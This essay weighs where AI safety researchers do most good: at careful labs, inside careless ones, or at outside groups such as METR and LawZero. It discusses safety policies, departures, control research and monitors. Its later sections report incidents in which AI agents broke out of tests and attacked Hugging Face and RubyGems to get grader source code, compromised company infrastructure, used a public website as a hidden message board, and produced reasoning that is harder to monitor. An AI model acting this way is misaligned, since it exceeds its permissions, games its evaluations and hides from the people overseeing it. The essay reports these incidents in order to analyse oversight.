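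In *Anthropic*, a published note on *Core views*, Matuschak objected that the company had said nothing about incentives. He argued that its founders, funders and staff would all face strong pressure to go faster, and that Anthropic needed to explain why they would resist it. He also wanted to know how Anthropic's actions would affect other companies.

### Does each careful company add a racer?

The history of the leading companies is the main evidence for the view that careful companies make the race worse. DeepMind's founders, who started the company in 2010, may have hoped to gather the best researchers under people who took the danger seriously, so that nobody would have to rush. This is a guess about their motives, but it closely resembles the plan people now propose for Anthropic. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

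In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later became public in a lawsuit. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They had already done a lot to advance capabilities. By Anthropic's own account, several of them helped to discover scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and the team then led the effort to train GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Its founders said it would have a single product, a safe superintelligence, so that it could ignore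 short-term commercial pressure. This plan should put less pressure on rivals than a new chatbot would, though the company still competes with them for researchers, chips and money.

| Company | Founded | What its founders wanted to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google reaching AGI first |
| Anthropic | 2021 | AI development without enough attention to safety |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Commercial pressure on safety work |

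None of the older companies dropped out when a new one arrived, so the number of competitors grew. Three times, people who all feared AGI failed to agree on which company they could trust with it. This may be the most worrying part of the history for anyone who wants safety researchers to gather in one place, because the plan works only if worried people keep trusting the same company and those who lose that trust don't found another.

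It is much harder to tell whether AGI is nearer because of these companies. Without OpenAI, Google might have moved slowly because it had no serious rival. But Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and another company might well have used it to build a large model. Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it either more careful or faster. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. By then, three years after Anthropic's founding, several companies were competing closely. But at roughly the same time, they began to rely more on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before answering, so we can't tell from the timing how much competition contributed.

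Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is one of the few events that come close to testing whether one company's restraint can slow the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November anyway, but the rush that followed might have begun six to eight months earlier if Anthropic had released Claude when it finished training. This suggests that a company that stays out of a race can delay it only until its closest competitor catches up.

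People who favour careful companies can point out that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, waited, while opponents can reply that OpenAI itself began as a careful company. Settling the argument would require knowing how other companies would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed. The most useful evidence would be internal records of why they moved release dates or changed their safety budgets, but very little of that is public.

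### Safety practices that rivals copy

A careful company could also lower the risk at its rivals by showing them that a precaution is practical. In *Core views*, Anthropic said it planned to publicly commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. It published such a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within the next eight months.

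| Company | First version | How it sets thresholds | A later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level | Dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Levels of risk for each dangerous capability, up to "critical" | Said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
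| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | "Critical capability levels" | Said in February 2025 that some safeguards might protect society only if other companies adopted them too |

All three policies work in much the same way. Each company describes a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company is supposed to strengthen its security or safeguards before going further.

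The order and the similarity suggest that OpenAI and Google DeepMind learned from Anthropic, but there are other explanations. Anthropic credited much of the idea to ARC Evals, the non-profit that became METR, and the UK government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Both would have pushed every company in the same direction. METR has since worked on trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to METR's *Featured Research*. So an outside organisation can also spread a practice, perhaps more easily than a competitor can. Still, it helped that one frontier company was willing to go first, because the others could no longer say that running a business that way was impossible.

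Copying a policy is also much easier than keeping it. Later changes by OpenAI and Google DeepMind make how much care they take, or how much good it would do, depend on what other companies do. Anthropic's example was supposed to raise its rivals' standards, but clauses like OpenAI's let the least careful company weaken the commitments of the rest.

The quality of the practice matters as well. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of one of the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes on its models. The part covered AI speeding up AI research, and METR concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's case. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research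 itself. Rivals who copied the survey method would copy its faults, but they could also copy the practice of letting an outsider examine a risk report and publish an unfavourable verdict, which is probably worth more than the survey.

Influence can start with the company that has the worse reputation. Soni reports that OpenAI promised on 16 September 2026 to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI systems, and released six of them. Anthropic published its measurements the next day and its report on Claude's unintended actions in October. The companies may have been responding to each other, or to the same public alarm.

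### A voice that governments hear

A company at the frontier knows things that governments can't easily find out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. For example, Anthropic reported in its September 2026 figures that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Soni puts the figure for March at 1%. An official who wanted to know how soon AI might improve itself would find those two numbers more useful than most outside forecasts.

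Anthropic also wants to influence the law. One of the five goals in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is for safety to become a universal practice backed by law. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, wrote that some of its goals depend on partners and governments. Anthropic has also said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

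Governments may listen to an AI company without agreeing with it. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulation and a broader slowdown in September 2026, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly argued that companies could pace AI safely on their own, and a government that would rather not regulate can choose to believe them over Amodei.

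The company also has its own interests, so officials have reason to be wary of its advice. A law that binds every developer might reduce the danger and also suit a company that already meets most of the law's requirements. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (October 2026) discussed a leaked draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had written. He thought it was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and it would have overridden so many state laws that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, though he also credits Anthropic with taking bold positions that seriously disadvantaged it. An independent group could have the same technical knowledge and fewer reasons to want a particular bill, but it would probably find it harder to get a meeting with officials.

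A warning from Anthropic would matter most if alignment turned out to be close to impossible. The company said in 2023 that it would then try to convince the world to stop developing advanced AI, and its warning would be very persuasive because it stood to lose most of its business. But Anthropic also wrote that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and people would have to decide how much evidence was enough. By October 2026 the company had filed to go public. People inside it may find it harder to conclude that development should stop as more money depends on continuing.

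## What happens at the companies they leave, and would spreading out do more?

When researchers who worry about safety gather at one careful company, other companies have fewer of them. The people most likely to quit over safety are those who care most about it, so this selection effect leaves the remaining staff less cautious on average. The cautious side is then more likely to lose the next dispute about a release or a safety budget.

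Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of a company's 100 senior staff would object to a risky release, and that its leaders back down if at least a third object. If 15 of the 40 leave, 25 of the remaining 85 would object, which is 29%, so the release goes ahead. Hiring replacements may not help. If the 15 new people have the same mix of views as the original staff, six of them would object, making 31 out of 100, which is still too few. Some of the objectors may then leave too.

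But departures can also frighten leaders, which may give each objector who stays more influence. If losing 15 people made leaders back down when only a quarter of the staff objected, the 25 objectors who stayed could stop the release. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies do fear departures, because staff who come to see their employer as the villain are harder to keep and to replace.

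### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was to receive the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised for aligning superintelligence. That November the board tried to remove Altman, reportedly because it thought he had misled its members, and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that Leike and three other safety-minded employees appear not to have signed, though Leike called on the board to resign. Altman kept his job. By mid-May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about safety had left.

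OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on Superalignment, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that it wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked. Leike resigned, saying that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* attributes Sutskever's departure to disagreements about how OpenAI handled safety research. OpenAI closed Sutskever and Leike's team in the week their resignations made the news, and said it would integrate the group more deeply into its other research.

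The shortage of computing power that Leike complained about occurred while he and his colleagues still worked at OpenAI, so their departures, which came after they lost the dispute, can't have caused it. The selection effect would have made OpenAI less careful after they left, but the evidence that this happened is mixed.

Some later events fit the prediction. NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* reports that OpenAI released a model in April 2025 although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off", and that it later admitted this was a mistake. The clause in OpenAI's safety policy about relaxing requirements in response to a rival dates from the same month. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, thinks its safety culture is still poor. In a statement quoted in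 Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) placed OpenAI among the top three companies, with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic led five of the six categories, but OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it tested its models more broadly and worked with a variety of outside testers. OpenAI also brought in METR that summer to investigate how its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Some OpenAI employees still take criticism seriously. Joshua Achiam, for example, publicly agreed with the core of Robinson's complaint.

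The index can't show what OpenAI would have done if the eight had stayed. It also compares companies with one another, so OpenAI could rank well even if all of them took too little care. Robinson had been at OpenAI for only three and a half years, yet he was among its longest-serving employees. Because so many staff are newer, the company's caution in 2026 probably depends more on whom it has hired since 2024 than on who left that spring. The record better fits a narrower version of the selection effect, in which OpenAI lost a team that worked on aligning future systems while its testing of current ones kept expanding.

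Whether a company could have kept someone also depends on why they left. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, an online post about safety staff at careless companies, a former OpenAI employee wrote that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant reason for leaving and that bad safety policies were not. Better policies alone would probably not have kept that person.

### How many people work on safety?

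The most recent count, published in March 2026, found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. It appeared in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). The companies declined to tell Olson how many people they had working on safety, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages.

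Only Anthropic's share of this total is public. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of Olson's column, puts it at 119, which leaves 254 across the other three companies. If the count is roughly right, Anthropic already employs almost a third of the safety staff at these four companies.

Glass.ai's estimates may be wrong. It used a broad definition of safety work, which included security and preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health, and it counted temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. But it could easily have missed people without safety in their job titles. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said the estimates were too low, but none of them gave a better figure. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams. That may well be true, but it makes the claim very hard for outsiders to check.

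### Ten people at a careless company

The best-known case for putting a few safety researchers in careless companies is *Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Shlegeris imagines a company that talks about the risks of AGI but doesn't take the danger of misaligned AI very seriously. Ten of its employees do take it seriously, but they have little influence, and all they can do is make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

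He thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially by collecting evidence of danger that might persuade their colleagues, putting safeguards in place, and doing alignment research aimed at producing a model that people could reasonably trust to take over the work. Their safeguards would have to use little computing power, because he imagines them having perhaps 3% of the company's total. The safeguards would also have to create almost no extra work for other teams, or the company would remove them. He is keen on control research, which develops safeguards meant to work even if an AI system is trying to get round them, because a small team can often handle most of the complicated parts itself.

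The best strategy depends on who is ahead. If the careless company has a clear lead, Shlegeris thinks careful companies behind it should perhaps focus on safety research that the leader can easily adopt, even if they do less to make their own systems safer. If several companies are level, the ten should focus on stopping their own employer from causing a catastrophe and leave research that benefits everyone to people at other companies. In both cases, researchers elsewhere can make the ten far more effective by giving them ready-to-use methods.

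The strongest objections in the comments came from people who doubted that a company would let the ten do even this much. One, who had worked at Google, thought almost every useful safeguard would make someone else's job harder, since even getting information from another team takes up that team's time. The commenter did see some room for checking the company's own use of its models after the fact. They also expected the ten to get about 0.3% of the computing power, a tenth of what Shlegeris had imagined, but thought the ten could still do useful work with it.

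Other commenters described ways the company might shut the ten out. It might restrict information to the teams that need it, or decide that people who worry about misalignment keep causing trouble and stop hiring them. If AI did most of the work, the company's leaders might move the most dangerous project to a small trusted group without telling the ten. The company might also prevent them from publishing evidence of danger. These problems are worst at the most careless companies, where the ten would also be most needed.

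A safety team can do harm even when nobody listens to it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that companies use alignment work to look responsible, which helps them avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. Those engineers may then work on making the models more capable.

Safety staff may also drift into other work. Izmailov had already moved from Superalignment to research on reasoning before OpenAI dismissed him, and some of the team that developed RLHF went on to put it into products. A commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested that the ten could choose safeguards that improve the product, such as catching attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. This would make the team popular, but each success would give the company a reason to ask for more such work, and the team might neglect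 dangers that customers never notice.

### Where does one more person help most?

The first few people on a safety team probably make more difference than the hundredth. Suppose that a team's effect grows with the logarithm of its size, so that going from 10 people to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. One more person on a team of n then adds an amount proportional to about 1/n. Multiply this by p, the company's chance of reaching AGI first, and by a, the share of the team's advice that the company acts on:

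benefit of one more person ≈ a × p / n

As an example with invented numbers, a careful company has 200 safety staff and a 0.3 chance of reaching AGI first, and a careless one has 10 and a 0.2 chance. If both act on all their safety staff's advice, one more person is worth 0.3/200 = 0.0015 at the careful company and 0.2/10 = 0.02 at the careless one, about 13 times as much. The careful company is the better choice only if the careless one acts on less than 7.5% as much of the advice, since 0.0015 is 7.5% of 0.02.

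By the same reasoning, all 210 people are best divided when one more person would do equal good at either company, which happens when team sizes are proportional to a × p.

| Advice the careless company acts on, compared with the careful one (invented) | Best number at the careful company | Best number at the careless company |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 126 | 84 |
| A quarter as much | 180 | 30 |
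| 7.5% as much | 200 | 10 |

So even a company that ignores three-quarters of the advice a careful one would take should have three times as many safety staff as it has now. Losing someone also does more harm when the team is small. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. He doesn't think this applies to Anthropic, where many others would put reasonable safeguards in place anyway, but he thinks it may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

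The logarithm is only an assumption. If a company ignores any team too small to cause it trouble, an eleventh person might achieve nothing, while twenty people arriving together might achieve a lot. It also matters who the people are. Some commenters on Shlegeris's post thought ten people with unusual political skill could accomplish something, but ten typical safety researchers probably couldn't.

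The formula also leaves out any help the new person gives the careless company in the race. Suppose that person lowers the company's r, the chance of catastrophe if it arrives first, by 0.002. If the company has a 0.2 chance of arriving first, total risk falls by 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004. But if r is 0.4 at the careless company and 0.2 at the careful one, a difference of 0.2, then shifting 0.002 of the chance of arriving first from the careful company to the careless one raises total risk by the same amount, which cancels the benefit. A safety researcher could easily cause a shift that small by making the product more useful or attracting a few good engineers. Someone joining a careless company should therefore prefer work that does little to speed it up, such as control research or securing the model weights.

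### Acting together across companies

Safety staff spread across rival companies can also act jointly. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", 867 by name and 267 anonymously, according to a copy of that day's list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher total the next day.

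The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted technical tools as well as rules, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the world may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight.

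Many of the signatories were senior, including Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* adds staff at Thinking Machines, Mistral and Microsoft. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

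So the letter is weak evidence that staff can move a reluctant employer. Company leaders had signed it too, and it called for government action while leaving the companies free to carry on as before. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked their companies directly to be more open and to encourage criticism. The Spokesman-Review reported that only 13 people signed the 2024 letter. Far more people were willing to speak up by 2026, but they were also asking less of their employers.

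Staff at rival companies can also tell one another what they would refuse to do. When the US Department of War was pressing AI companies to drop some of their ethical limits, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports their argument that the government was dividing the companies by making each fear the other would give in. They said this could work only if none of the companies knew where the others stood. The joint refusals that Alexander proposed for OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on the same openness.

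A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants to make this kind of cooperation last. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026, the week Coxon left Anthropic. It aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers jointly hold a company to its safety commitments, according to a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times. Mishkin suggested people at AI companies consider whether to leave, but also how to use their leverage if they stay. By then, staff at several companies were already discussing safety in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some were urging their executives to pause development.

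Cooperating with people outside the company can be risky. In October 2026 three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, said that OpenAI had fired them the week before. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

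OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach of trust was more serious than their letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI also promised to place outside assessors inside the company. Wiblin writes that the Wall Street Journal traced the dismissals to a leak investigation. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the breach was, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

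If the three researchers are right, OpenAI itself removed cautious staff who wanted to stay. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may have a similar effect. The three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly, and people who are afraid to talk to METR or to counterparts at other companies can do much less good by staying.

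## Would safety researchers do more outside the frontier companies?

Several researchers left frontier companies in 2026 and said publicly that they feared what those companies were building. Some had worked on making models more capable and others on making them safe, so their departures affect the total risk differently.

### Who left, and what they had been doing

Jacob Coxon did capabilities research. He spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He still held shares in OpenAI.

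Financial Express (2026) reports that Coxon called accepting the race "a hubristic gamble". He argued that nobody should try to solve alignment in a hurry unless they were extraordinarily confident that there was no better path. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, and he was leaving the industry altogether. He didn't accuse either company of faking that work.

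Joe Benton left his safety research job at Anthropic to join METR about two weeks before Coxon left. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR at around the same time, and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, resigned too. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that his next job would be helping more people work on catastrophic risks from AI. All three planned to keep working on safety.

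Other people left over particular decisions. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, left over a deal with the Pentagon that he said lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. He said he had spent months asking for stronger restrictions. In July, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Google had signed the deal despite opposition from around 600 employees. In February, Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, left in the same week. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that he had found it hard to make sure an organisation's principles really guided what it did.

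### What each kind of departure changes

When a capabilities researcher quits, the company probably slows down slightly. If its rivals are less careful, a more dangerous company becomes slightly more likely to reach AGI first. If all the companies are equally dangerous, that shift in odds does no harm, and alignment research may gain a little time.

Coxon's departure at least took his labour out of the race, but capabilities researchers who change employers don't slow the field down in this way. In June 2026, two senior Google researchers, Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer and AlphaFold's John Jumper, announced moves to OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week, taking their skills to Google's rivals (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

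For safety researchers, the comparison is between helping one company and helping several. In the formula for total risk, an insider who lowers one company's r by d achieves a reduction of p × d. An outsider who lowers every company's r by g achieves a reduction of g, because the values of p add up to 1. So leaving reduces the risk if

g > p × d

If p is 0.3 (an invented figure), a researcher who leaves a company has to do only 30% as much good at each company as they did inside one. If their old employer hires a replacement who does half as much good, the threshold falls to 15%, although the job may take the replacement away from useful work elsewhere.

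But an outsider who can influence only their old employer has no such advantage. To justify leaving, they have to do as much good there as before, or half as much if the company hires that replacement, and with less information. Leaving therefore looks best for people whose work can affect every company, for example by setting a testing standard that all of them adopt.

### Bengio's case for leaving

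On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The companies can't control the systems they are building. In a speech in September, Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, had said that they admit the danger but have no convincing technical solution.
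2. Safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.
3. The chief executives say they can't stop. They argue that China must not get self-improving AI before the United States, and each American company thinks it must beat the others because only it would deploy the technology morally. Bengio rejects these arguments because he thinks no company, and neither country, is prepared to build AI safely.
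4. Governments probably won't regulate in time, even though the companies are asking them to.
5. Non-profits like his own LawZero answer to no shareholders and can work on safer designs, but they lack time and people. So researchers who put safety first should leave the companies and help.

Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay, and concedes that they have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. He also admits that he made a similar mistake. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he changed course only after ChatGPT came out.

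Even if Bengio is right that every company is about equally dangerous, safety researchers can usefully lower r wherever they work. His case for leaving therefore depends mostly on his claim that safety work inside the companies achieves too little. He judges that work by whether it slows the race, which seems too narrow to me. Someone who secures model weights or catches an AI system misbehaving might prevent a catastrophe without slowing anyone down.

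He also recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control. The plan collapsed within a year, he writes, because neither side would leave the race first. The example is a good argument for an agreement between rivals, but it doesn't show what would have happened if one side had stopped on its own, which is closer to what he is asking individual researchers to do. He is also recruiting for his own organisation, so he has an interest in the answer.

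### What the people who stay say

Few people at the companies seem to have replied publicly to Bengio's letter. The closest thing to an answer came a month earlier, when some of Coxon's colleagues responded to his resignation.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic who had been Benton's manager, wrote that Coxon was right about what people at the company believed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. Hubinger later clarified that he thought the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

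So Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the danger and differs mainly in thinking that Anthropic is doing its best. He didn't say what difference he makes by staying there. Someone could reasonably conclude from his statement either that more people should look for a plan at the companies with the strongest models, or that a company without a plan should stop.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, said that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Speaking for himself and not for the company, he also said that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

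Benton describes the same dilemma among his former colleagues. If they stop, less conscientious people may replace them, but if they carry on, they may take part in enormous harm. The risk of a less conscientious replacement is probably the best reason for a safety researcher to stay, especially where managers would prefer someone less troublesome.

Some leaders who stay at frontier companies want outsiders to make them slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once people grasp the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own. They are asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint, though Bengio responds that they already have a choice.

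Some security experts disagree with both groups about how to read the recent incidents. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Hall (2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*) that these had generally been security incidents, and that better security might be a more attainable place to start than alignment. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed operational failures for its models' break-ins during tests, but in September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. If Dinaburg is right, much of the most urgent work is fixing the companies' own systems, which employees are better placed to do than evaluators at a non-profit.

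### Evaluators need an invitation

Benton thinks politicians won't be willing to restrain AI development while no one outside the companies can see the frontier. A company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He joined METR partly to show that independent checks are possible.

METR's work depends on what the companies allow. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The two organisations analysed more than 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and found that most of the attackers wanted the source code of the software that would grade them. OpenAI had first suggested that the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, but they had already found a way to cheat. OpenAI might never have published that correction if it had investigated alone.

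But the data OpenAI shared was limited, and the investigators called their review "brief", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, half-joked that it was a "slop-vestigation", because there was so much to analyse that the team had to rely heavily on AI. OpenAI also didn't involve outside investigators in a related case in which agents compromised part of its own infrastructure. Daniel Kokotajlo and other researchers consider that case much more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face.

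Outsiders also need people inside the companies who will answer their questions. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, METR's main technical contact during the investigation, shows how easily outsiders can lose such a contact. If every employee who wanted to help METR left to join it, METR would find it harder to learn what was happening inside the companies.

Even full transcripts may become less useful. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed warned its board that the reasoning models write out before acting could become too opaque for people to check. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that a research manager at OpenAI fully agreed with their recommendations, and that Pachocki had already acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Evaluators may need companies both to hand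 over transcripts and to train models so that their reasoning stays readable.

Researchers have found some incidents without being invited by the company to investigate. One group discovered OpenAI agents using a German website as a message board, and concluded that OpenAI seemed to have known and said nothing. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) describes a second group's report that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software repository, in May. These cases left traces on the public internet, but an AI system that took over computers inside its own company might leave none that outsiders could find.

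The law doesn't make up for this. California requires companies to report "critical" AI incidents, but according to NPR, the OpenAI incidents fell below the threshold. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which also works on securing advanced AI, told NPR that outsiders were relying on developers to investigate thoroughly and report honestly, and that developers were doing neither. Benton wants companies to report near-misses as well as incidents, disclose how close they are to AI that improves itself, and let outsiders check whether their safety policies meet a minimum standard.

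Government evaluators can lose access too. In October 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #190* that the UK's AISI had regained its access, so it must have lost it for a time. Anthropic has proposed giving independent auditors access comparable to an employee's, which would help, but a company that grants access voluntarily can usually withdraw it.

When evaluators do get good information, it can have a large effect. In November METR published a report on how much AI is accelerating AI research, a question it had examined at Anthropic using internal data. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #194* that many people then expected powerful AI much sooner, though he thought some of them had changed their minds too much.

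### Can LawZero build an alternative in time?

An organisation that builds its own AI needs less cooperation from the frontier companies. LawZero, which Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is working on a model that has no goals of its own and only makes honest predictions about how the world works, according to Fortune (2026). Developers could build more capable systems on top of it, or use it to oversee AI agents from other companies.

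For example, an agent might propose deleting a set of files. The predictor would estimate the chance that this would cause serious damage, and a simple rule would block the action if the chance was above, say, 1%. An agent would find it harder to persuade a predictor without goals than a monitor with goals. But a frontier company would have to install the predictor, give it access to everything the company's agents did and accept the delays. LawZero would then depend on the companies almost as much as METR does.

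Bengio also thinks developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. In a description of an interview recorded in April 2026, Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice. He reports that they also think the frontier is moving so fast, and costs so much to match, that LawZero may arrive too late to matter.

The second objection is hard to dismiss. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $183 million a day. Canada and Germany have promised LawZero about $200 million, roughly what Anthropic takes in every day. That $200 million might pay for one frontier training run at 2025 prices, with little left for the failed experiments that usually come first. Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more.

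LawZero could still matter without matching the frontier if a cheaper predictor could reliably oversee a more capable agent, but nobody has shown that it can. A safety researcher who thinks this approach is the most promising has a strong reason to join, because LawZero needs people and the frontier companies are mostly building something else. A specialist in testing current models has a much weaker reason to join.

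### Telling the public and lawmakers

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, and people listen to them because they have worked at the companies. Coxon's thread had more than 115 million views, according to Antonin, and lawmakers from both major American parties responded to it.

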